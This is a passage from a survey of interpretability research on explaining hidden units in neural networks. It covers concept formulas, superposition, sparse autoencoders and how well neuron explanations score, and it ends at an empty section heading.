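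The optimal search is practical for a few units but slow for a large network. At the rate reported for Broden, searching all 512 units of the ResNet-18 layer would take about 34 days on one workstation. La Rosa and Gilpin also use part of their calculation to guide an ordinary beam search, which would finish the same layer in about 18 hours. They suggest running the beam search first and keeping the optimal search for units that appear to have a clear meaning, since the optimal search is slowest on units that match no formula well.

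### Drawing labels from a larger hierarchy

Another response to low scores is to use a larger vocabulary. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) object that nobody has shown that the categories people choose in advance are the right ones for a network. They use concept induction, a form of logical reasoning that looks for a class containing all of one set of examples and none of another. The classes come from a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.

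The researchers studied a layer of 64 units in a network trained to distinguish ten kinds of scene. For each unit, the positive examples were images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were images that activated it to 20% or less. The program returned the class, or pair of classes, that best separated the two sets. The researchers then tested this label on new pictures they found by searching Google Images for it.

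The test on new pictures was necessary because a label could fit the original images well and still fail on new ones. The label "plank, casserole" was correct for 99.8% of the original images, but only 3.75% of the new pictures found with those words activated the unit. "Dishcloth, toaster" scored 99.9% on the original images and 16% on the new ones. When few images activate a unit, a label can score well on the original images just because it applies to few of them, much as the rule "never this class" scores well for an output unit.

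Twenty labels passed the test, and for 19 of them the unit's activation was significantly higher on matching pictures than on others. The units differ widely in how often other pictures also activate them. In a final test on held-back pictures, 91% of crosswalk pictures activated the unit labelled "crosswalk", as did 29% of other pictures. For "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road, the figures were 97.5% and 85%, so activation of this unit is weak evidence that a picture shows one. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that pictures of other things still activate the units significantly, and say this leaves room for refinement.

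The test is also weaker than they describe. They say these percentages include only pictures that bring a unit to at least 80% of its maximum activation, or 8.72 for the crosswalk unit. If 91% of the crosswalk pictures reached that level, their mean activation would be at least 7.9, but the reported mean is 4.17. The percentages seem to include every picture that activates the unit at all. Consistent with this, in all 20 cases the median activation on other pictures is zero exactly when the percentage for those pictures is below 50.

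In practice, not all of the 2 million classes can be used as labels. The images are linked to the hierarchy only by the names of objects that annotators had already marked in them, so a class can become a label only if it is connected to one of these objects. Dalal and colleagues point out that a unit may instead respond to lines, round shapes, contrast or colours, which their background knowledge does not describe.

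### How the vocabulary and the images shape the answer

The methods in this section can return only concepts that someone has supplied. Bau and colleagues wrote that theirs "works only as well as the underlying data set", because a unit that detects something absent from Broden gets a low score even if its meaning is clear. Mu and Andreas add that a missing label is not evidence that the network lacks the concept, which matters when using these methods to look for bias.

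The choice of images matters as much as the list of words. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different probing datasets lead to very different explanations of the same model, and that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. It would be odd for a network to recognise a bedroom by first detecting something harder to learn than a bedroom, so they recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

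Their studies with people also suggest a limit on vocabulary size, since explanations became much less useful in practice when they involved more than 32 concepts. A formula for one unit stays within this limit, but describing a whole layer takes more concepts. Even with a single label per unit, the 512 units in Mu and Andreas's study used about 196 different concepts. A larger vocabulary can therefore improve the description of each unit while making the whole network harder to understand.

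Open-vocabulary methods try to avoid relying on a fixed set of labels. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user write any list of concepts. A second neural network, trained to match text with regions of images, marks where each concept appears, and the method then searches for formulas as usual. No one has to label the images by hand, so the method can use images from the field of the network being explained.

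This matters most when no labelled dataset suits the task. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K, a labelled collection of everyday scenes, to probe a network that identifies bird species. The concepts that best matched its strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are high for this literature, but neither concept has anything to do with identifying birds. When they instead used bird pictures and a list of species, colours and body parts, the mean IoU for the strongest activations rose from 0.052 to 0.077. In a study with 100 people, the average rating for relevance to the task rose from 1.51 to 4.30 on a five-point scale. The rating for how well the concepts matched the highlighted areas hardly changed, rising from 3.17 to 3.32.

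On scene pictures that people had already labelled, the machine-made labels gave scores similar to those from the human labels. But for the strongest activations, only 56% of the concepts in the explanations matched, even though the network being explained, the pictures and the list of concepts were the same. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" in one version and "video player" in the other. Others were mistakes by the labelling network, which often labelled upright tanks as arcade machines. In other cases, both versions missed a visual pattern for which the list had no word.

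The proposed remedy is to let users revise the list of concepts. One unit seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which were not on the list, and the search had returned "trade name" and related words with an IoU of 0.093. After the researchers added the missing concepts, the new formula included them and scored higher. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that the explanation stays faithful to the unit because the user changes only the list, and the search drops any concept that fits worse than the ones it already has.

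That safeguard keeps out suggestions that do not fit the activations, but not those that fit by chance. If a person adds words for what a unit's strongest images show and then scores the new formula on the same images, the IoU will probably rise. New pictures, like those that exposed "plank, casserole", would be a fairer test. The labelling network is another limitation. La Rosa and Gilpin note that current labelling networks are poor at marking patterns, and some units respond to patterns instead of objects.

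## Choosing which internal variable to explain

Rules over inputs and formulas over concepts both describe one hidden unit at a time. If a network spreads each concept over many units, neither a better search nor a larger vocabulary will find a clear meaning for a single unit. Odense's test with principal components suggested that the choice of variable matters, because using them made one network's final layer easier to explain and the final layers of two others harder.

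### Concepts spread over many units

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives an early argument against explaining units one by one in networks that model human intuition, including perception and fluent speech. He rejects the simplest theory, in which each unit stands for a word and each connection for how strongly two words are associated, because a unit only adds up weighted inputs and applies a function to the total. Traditional AI programs use symbols with simple meanings, but they get their power from complex operations on those symbols. Smolensky argues that a network with simple operations must therefore have more complicated meanings. He accepts that word-like units might be enough to model how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions.

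He proposes that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. His example is Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the English past tense, which represents "go" as a large pattern over features of sound. One of these features is "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Each feature has an exact meaning, though not one that most speakers would recognise. Rumelhart and McClelland knew what each feature meant because they took the features from linguistics, but nobody has such definitions for the hidden units of a trained network.

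Smolensky's view implies that a complete and precise description of such a system is generally practical only below the level of familiar concepts, and that a description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He says he is formulating this hypothesis, not defending its scientific merits. The low IoU scores of concept formulas are consistent with it, but missing labels or badly chosen thresholds could also explain them.

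### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism that would produce such patterns. They treat a network's activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction in activation space, which has one axis per unit. They find "feature" hard to define, but loosely use it to mean a property of the input that would reliably have its own unit in a large enough network. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units, so their directions overlap. Some units must then be polysemantic, as Mu and Andreas found for 31% of the units in their image network.

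*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two units. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. When several colours are present, their directions add up. To read a colour back, we multiply each unit's value by the matching number in that colour's direction, add the two products, and replace a negative result with 0, as a ReLU does.

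| Colours present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Red read back | Green read back | Blue read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| green and blue | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reconstructs a single colour perfectly and two colours at half strength, while three cancel out. Unit 1 happens to point along red, though green and blue lower its value. Unit 2 matches no colour, but rises with green and falls with blue, so the exact rule for "unit 2 is above 0.5" is "green and not blue". This rule is short and correct, but it describes a by-product of how the colours share the hidden space.

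This arrangement causes little error if colours are rare. Suppose each colour is present with probability p, independently of the others. We measure error as the squared difference between the true and recovered values, summed over the three colours. The triangle's error is 0 when at most one colour is present, 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are, so its average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two colours a unit each and drop the third. The best constant guess for the missing colour is p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p).

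| Probability of each colour | Average error, triangle | Average error, one colour dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.563 | 0.25 |

Overlap causes errors only when two colours occur together, with probability roughly p² for each pair, while dropping a colour causes errors whenever that colour appears, with probability p. When features are rare, overlap therefore causes far fewer errors than dropping them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about real networks, where rare features are natural candidates for superposition and frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

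Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements. Their small networks were trained to compress a list of artificial features into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstruct it. In networks with two hidden dimensions and five features of different importance, the result depended on how often each feature was zero.

- When features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three.
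- When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions.
- When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network stored all five as a pentagon.

Without a ReLU at the output, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference, such as the −0.5 that green adds to red.

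The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so more dimensions leave room for far more features. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger ones, but say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their artificial features are mostly independent, and they chose how rare to make them. The hidden layer in these experiments has no activation function, so the network would work equally well if the whole triangle or pentagon were rotated. Most hidden units do have an activation function, which Elhage and colleagues expect to encourage features to line up with units. Training would then face two opposing pressures, and theory alone cannot settle which is stronger in a given network.

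### Whether units are better than random directions

Two experiments on image networks seem to give opposite answers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the held-out images that most strongly activated a given unit. They then did the same for a random direction, which is a random weighted mixture of all the units in the layer. In both a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, the top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as the top images for single units. For example, the top images for one random direction in the digit classifier were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual units.

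Bau and colleagues tested this claim with their rotation experiment. The number of matched concepts fell by 80% after a full rotation of the axes, and by less after smaller ones. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, rotation would have changed which concepts the variables matched but not how many. A longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports significant drops for two versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects.

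Both results can be right, because the experiments measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged a handful of top images by eye. A trained network tends to give similar images similar activations, so the top images for almost any direction will probably look alike. Szegedy and colleagues note that this kind of inspection does not explain how a network behaves on other inputs. Bau and colleagues compared each variable with labelled pixels across a whole dataset, which is a harder test. A random mixture of 256 units gives each unit a weight of about 1/16, so a concept that activates mainly one unit barely affects the mixture.

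Bau and colleagues have the stronger evidence, at least for the layer they studied, but it shows only that units are clearer in meaning than random directions, not that they are the clearest directions. A direction chosen for a purpose, like green in the triangle, may have a clearer meaning than any unit. The answer may also vary between networks. Elhage and colleagues report that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, correspond clearly to features such as curves, whereas such units seem rare in language models.

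### The cost of explaining groups

If one unit is too little to explain, we could explain groups of units. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that information may be spread over several units, but they analyse their 64-unit layer one unit at a time and leave groups for later work. Sixty-four units form 2,016 pairs, 41,664 groups of three, and 2⁶⁴ subsets of all sizes, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A program that checked a million subsets per second would need about 585,000 years, and 64 units is a small layer. The same exponential growth makes an exhaustive search over a unit's inputs impractical.

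A subset of units also leaves out their weights. Green and blue in the triangle depend on the same two units and differ only in the weights. There are infinitely many possible directions, so nobody can find the useful ones by listing candidates.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) avoids the search by using matrix factorisation. The method arranges a layer's activations on one image in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each feature map, and approximates the table as a sum of a few simple patterns. Each pattern is a group of maps that are active together in certain places. This reduces tens of thousands of activations to a handful of groups that a person can inspect. However, the grouping loses information, and each image needs its own set of groups.

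### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns one set of directions for all inputs. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the network under study. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here x is the list of activations of one layer on one input. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, whose entries are called latents. The function σ is often a ReLU, which sets many latents to zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. The set of directions is called a dictionary.

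In the simplest version, training lowers the quantity

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … ).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Choosing λ trades accuracy against simplicity, as choosing β does for M-of-N rules, but it also determines which variables exist.

In the triangle, a dictionary with one direction per colour can represent green alone with a single latent at strength 1. A dictionary made of the two units and their negatives needs two latents, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is higher. When colours usually occur alone, the penalty favours the colours over the units, even though the autoencoder isn't given a list of colours.

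The penalty can also favour the wrong variables. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always occur together at strength 1. Representing them with separate latents gives a total penalty of 2. A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, so the autoencoder will merge the features. A wide dictionary with spare latents can make the opposite error and list a combination of features as if it were a separate feature. In the triangle, red and green together have a penalty of 2 as separate latents, but a penalty of 1 if a fourth latent is reserved for the pair.

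Later designs change how the autoencoder limits its active latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that the simple penalty rewards smaller latent values even when the same latents stay active, which distorts their strengths. Researchers introduced gated autoencoders to address this problem. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest latents for each example, and BatchTopK lets that number vary between examples because some contain more structure than others. The survey stresses that researchers choose the width of the dictionary without knowing how many features the network has. It uses the word "latent" because nobody has yet established that latents are the network's own features.

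These dictionaries are large. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose used 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and about 131,000 for one layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B.

Many latents have narrow and recognisable meanings. Paulo and Belrose used a language model to describe every latent in two of their Pythia dictionaries, then measured how well each description predicted where the latent was active. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8. One latent responds to percent signs after numbers (0.95) and another to adverbs of frequency such as "often" (0.94). These properties would be awkward to express as rules over tokens or polysemantic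 units. However, the lowest quarter of descriptions scored below 0.62, so not every latent in a dictionary gets a clear description.

### Different runs find different features

If a network has one true set of features and sparse autoencoders find it, two autoencoders trained on the same layer should agree. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

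This standard is fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Even so, only 42% of the latents in the Pythia dictionaries were shared, and 30% in Llama. With nine dictionaries for the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight, which amounts to more than 100,000 unmatched latents for a single layer.

Many of the unmatched latents have good descriptions. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary has an unrelated and much vaguer description. A single run can therefore miss features a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, not a complete list of the features a network uses.

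Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. TopK autoencoders agreed less than those with a ReLU and the simple penalty, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries of this second kind had found over 90% agreement. The main objection to treating latents as a network's true variables is therefore stronger for the larger dictionaries that researchers now use.

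*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) offers a partial defence of latents as the variables to explain. It estimates the probability that a latent similar to a given one would appear in an independent run. Latents with a high probability carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Two runs can therefore differ in thousands of latents but share the ones that matter most to the model's output.

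They also found structure among the unstable latents. A network may store a group of related properties in a plane, and any two perpendicular lines in that plane can serve as its axes. Two autoencoders may find the same plane but use different axes, so none of their latents match. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed in an artificial model that autoencoders can recover the same subspace but represent it with different individual directions. In these cases the subspace may be a better thing to explain than any latent in it, though several dimensions are harder to describe in words than one.

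Researchers are also trying to make the learned features unique. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to give nearly the same dictionary and latents, apart from their order and signs. Older dictionary-learning methods often have this property. One obstacle is that most sparse autoencoders allow only positive latents, so a property with two opposite directions, such as hot and cold, needs two latents instead of one. Better data alone may not solve the problem, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can behave alike without learning reproducible features.

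### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a stable dictionary describes the reconstruction x̂, not the original activation x. The difference x − x̂, called the residual error, is part of what the later layers receive, but no latent describes it. In the triangle, red and green together are reconstructed at half strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as the original activation. The usual measure, the share of variance explained, also makes small errors seem less important than they are. If a dictionary accounts for 90% of the variance in a layer's activations, the typical error is about 32% as long as the typical activation (measured from the average), because √0.1 is about 0.32.

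The error may contain features too rare for the dictionary to include. Paulo and Belrose also cite research suggesting that some features are irreducibly nonlinear, so the error may contain structure that has no single direction. In either case, an explanation that uses only latents could miss a cause of the network's behaviour.

A small error would not prove that the latents are correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from a real network's activations in ways that make recovery harder, but the test shows that training does not guarantee recovery. The researchers also compared trained dictionaries with random ones.

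*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions whether directions are the right thing to explain at all. In a linear network, doubling a direction's strength would double its effect on every later layer. In a ReLU network, it can also switch later units on or off. For example, a later unit that computes ReLU(s − 1), where s is the strength of a direction, outputs 0 when s is 0.5 and 1 when s is 2. The label "this direction means water" omits the strength at which the direction begins to affect that unit. An alternative is to describe regions of activation space within which the same later units stay on. The exact trees of Nguyen and colleagues are based on these regions, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of units.

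### Results on practical tasks

A dictionary can be useful even if it isn't the network's true list of features. One test is whether its latents help with tasks that have measurable results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model, including requests unlike those in the training data. They reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a layer's activations. Citing this result and parallel work, the team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

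*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of classification tasks. Latents sometimes beat the standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of standard methods did not consistently improve results. They also seemed to help find misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results without them. In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

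*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* itself lists earlier studies that found uses for latents. Marks and colleagues used latents to find and remove bias in classifiers, Smith and Brinkmann found undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and Karvonen and colleagues prevented a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) when little labelled data was available. The paper objects that each study examined a single example in detail, and that their comparisons with other methods varied in rigour. It does not rule out that latents are useful for other tasks.

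Another reply is that classification is an unfavourable test for autoencoders. Training optimises a probe to detect a particular property, using labelled examples of it. An autoencoder is trained without such labels, so its main advantage should be in revealing properties that nobody thought to label. The harmful-intent test also assumed that a classifier works better on unfamiliar data if it uses only a few meaningful concepts. That assumption could be wrong even if every latent had an accurate description. These replies limit what the negative results show, but they are not positive evidence for autoencoders.

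Researchers also disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, mentions the *AxBench* paper, which reports that simple methods steer better than sparse autoencoders. The page also mentions a reply in which, according to its title, autoencoders can outperform the simple methods.

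### A longer list of variables

Sparse autoencoders solve one part of the dimensionality problem. Training finds a set of candidate directions without testing 2⁶⁴ groups of units, and each input activates only a few of these directions. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, the number of features active at once is far smaller than the number of units, which is far smaller than the number of features, which is far smaller than the number of possible patterns of active features.

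If exactly 32 of a dictionary's 32,768 latents are active on each input, they can form about 10¹⁰⁹ patterns. This is far fewer than the 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ that would be possible without the sparsity limit, but still too many to list. A dictionary can identify the parts of an activation without explaining how the network treats each combination of them.

Transcoders can be used to study how one set of latents leads to the next. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it receives a layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output, so it approximates what the layer computes rather than describing activations at one point. Researchers can combine the decoder directions of one transcoder with the encoder weights of a later one to calculate how strongly one latent directly contributes to another. The later latent then has a weighted sum of inputs, like an ordinary hidden unit, so we can again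 ask which combinations of inputs switch it on.

With a transcoder, explaining a variable on a single input may be much easier. If 32 earlier latents are active, the sum has at most 32 terms from that layer, and each term may have a readable name. But a rule that covers all inputs has to account for every latent, because any of them might be active. Llama 3 8B passes 4,096 numbers between its layers, so replacing them with 131,072 latents multiplies the fan-in by 32. The ordered search of Odense and d'Avila Garcez would then have about 8.6 billion candidate rules for each variable, up from 8.4 million. A transcoder also introduces its own error, and its designer has to choose its width.

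Changing the dictionary's design may make the list of features easier to use without making it short. Some newer autoencoders must reconstruct activations at several widths, which encourages a core of broad features with more specific ones added later. Paulo and Belrose suggest that a hierarchy may suit the problem better than a flat list, because researchers have broken latents into more specific ones, and a broad feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. On this view, there may be no natural point to stop dividing features.

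At one minute per latent, a person would need about 2,185 hours to read the list of 131,072 latents for one Llama layer. That is more than a year of full-time work, and the model has 32 layers. Researchers therefore have other language models write most of the descriptions, as Paulo and Belrose did for their much smaller dictionaries.

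## Testing whether an explanation is right

Any description of a hidden unit predicts when the unit will be active, so researchers can test it against the unit's real activations. The result depends heavily on which activations they use. A description can fit the twenty inputs that activate a unit most strongly and still be wrong about most of what the unit does.

### The whole range of activations

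Many methods use only a unit's strongest activations (Network Dissection, for example, keeps the top 0.5%). Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect this leaves out. They used ResNet-50, an image network, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each unit (again a whole feature map), they set the activation to 0 and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. They then sorted the images by activation and added up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction.

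| Images with the highest activation | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block of layers | Share of effect, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 100 images make up 0.2% of the images but account for 1.5% of the effect, so they matter more than average. A description based on them still leaves out the other 98.5%. Part of the rest comes from small changes spread over thousands of images, and that part may have no simple description.

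A unit's lower activations can also have a different meaning from its highest ones. One unit in the last block responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so anyone who looked only at the top images would miss the dogs.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. In an invented example, "3 × skiing + 1 × dog" predicts an activation of 3 for a picture of a skier, 1 for a dog and 4 for both. A second network, trained to match text with images, estimates how likely each concept is to be present. The method fits the weights to the whole range of activations. It adds concepts one at a time, stopping at ten or when another concept would not improve the fit enough. Like Towell and Shavlik's weighted rules, the sum can include weak influences and give them less weight than strong ones.

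### Predicting activations on new inputs

A description should also hold for inputs that were not used to write it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this test for GPT-2 XL, using the larger model GPT-4 in two roles.

1. As the explainer, GPT-4 reads the five text excerpts that activate a unit most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.
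2. As the simulator, GPT-4 reads only the description and predicts the unit's activation on each token of other excerpts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 for predictions that rise and fall exactly in step with the unit and 0 for unrelated ones.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a typical description: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". OpenAI reports that GPT-4 described all 307,200 units, and that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. A later count found about 1,700 high scores, or 0.6% of the units. According to OpenAI, most of these well-explained units are not very interesting, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

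Oikarinen and Weng adapted the test to images. They used different networks for the two roles, because a single network could make the same mistake about a concept in both roles and still get a high score. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that, on 10,000 held-out images, their weighted sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the units in ResNet-50's last block. The best earlier method reached 0.19, and Network Dissection reached 0.12. A correlation of 0.38 still leaves about 86% of the variation in activation unexplained.

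### Testing the best descriptions more closely

High simulation scores turned out to be weak evidence that a description is right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, looking for two kinds of error. To find false alarms, the researchers had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put them into sentences, and checked whether the unit was active. To find missed cases, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the unit and checked whether the description covered them.

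On average, a unit was active on 64% of the inputs that matched its description (precision), and the description covered 50% of the inputs that activated the unit (recall). For example, a unit described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and a unit for colour words was active on "violet" but not on "magenta". The real pairs of units and descriptions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.56, compared with zero for random pairs, so the descriptions carried some information.

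Huang and colleagues explain the gap with an invented unit that is active only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong. The simulation score uses ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt could show the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The wrong description would therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

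A description can also be too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. EleutherAI notes that simulation scoring gives higher scores to descriptions with high recall, so the broad description is more likely to pass.

Vague wording also makes an explanation hard to test, because a test needs a definite prediction. GPT-4 described one unit as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the unit should be active on a question mark. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the descriptions. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may suit explanations better than English. The rules and concept formulas in earlier sections make definite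 predictions, at least once their literals are clearly defined.

### Scoring a unit that is rarely active

Fidelity, which studies of unit descriptions usually call accuracy, is a particularly poor score for rarely active units. Suppose a unit is active on 50 of 10,000 test inputs (0.5%). The table compares five possible rules for this unit.

| When the rule says "on" | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
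|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 99.5% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| on 25 of the 50 active inputs | 99.75% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| on all 50 and 50 others | 99.5% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| on all 50 and 450 others | 95.5% | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |
| on exactly the 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The rule "never on" scores well for the same reason that "never this class" did for output units. It ties with one rule that finds every activation and beats another that also finds them all but has more false alarms. F1 gives "never on" a low score because it ignores inputs on which both the rule and the unit are off.

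Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used the same idea to test 18 scores. They took the best available description of each unit and either deleted half of its positive labels at random or doubled their number by adding false ones. These changes correspond to the second and third rows of the table, and both should lower a sound score. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of the test.

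Five scores passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over many cut-offs. Accuracy fell for only 24% of units when half the labels were missing. Recall never fell when extra labels were added. This is a serious problem because researchers commonly ask people whether a description fits a unit's top images, which measures only recall.

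Even a good scoring method can be unreliable if the test inputs are poorly chosen. With inputs drawn evenly from the dataset, correlation fell for 99.9% of units after false labels were added. When half the inputs came from the unit's top activations, as in the GPT-2 XL study, it fell for only 60%. Tests that generate new inputs from a description tend instead to favour narrow descriptions. A generator given "stop after don't" would never produce "won't stop", so the test could not reveal that the description leaves out that case.

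In a second comparison, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used units with known meanings, such as output units that each stand for one class, and checked whether each score ranked the right description above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, followed by cosine similarity. Correlation is also the safer choice because cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation. They stress that a reliable score must pass both of their tests, but that passing does not prove a score is reliable.

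### Asking people about rare concepts

People can check scores produced by other networks, but this is expensive when concepts are rare. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three people label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one description would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain no example of the concept. If a concept appears in 0.5% of images, a sample of 90 would miss it about 64% of the time.

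Raters' mistakes add to the difficulty. In a pilot study, raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of 10,000 images show a concept, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 1,290 others.

To reduce the cost, the researchers mostly showed people images on which the unit was strongly active and a labelling network predicted the concept, then gave these images less weight in the score to correct for the uneven selection. They also combined the ratings using the labelling network's prediction for each image and an estimate of how often raters make mistakes. Together, these steps cut the cost by a factor of about 150, to $0.72 per description with two raters and 90 images. Because the labelling network's predictions can influence the final score, the result is not purely a human judgement.

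Oikarinen and colleagues used this procedure to compare five methods on 100 units from each of two image networks. The weighted-sum method, limited to one concept per unit, had the highest average correlation, at 0.19. The other four averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Two of these four used large language models to write detailed descriptions, and the researchers attribute the weak results of those two partly to the methods' focus on top activations. The winning method relies on a related labelling network, which could have helped it, but it also came first when the researchers left that network's guesses out of the combined ratings.

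Rating errors may have lowered all of these figures, but a correlation of 0.19 is still very low, corresponding to about 4% of the variation in activation. The estimates are also rough. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* gives an expected error of 12% to 16%, and a later version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), gives 20% to 25% despite using three raters and 180 images per unit.

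### Changing the dataset

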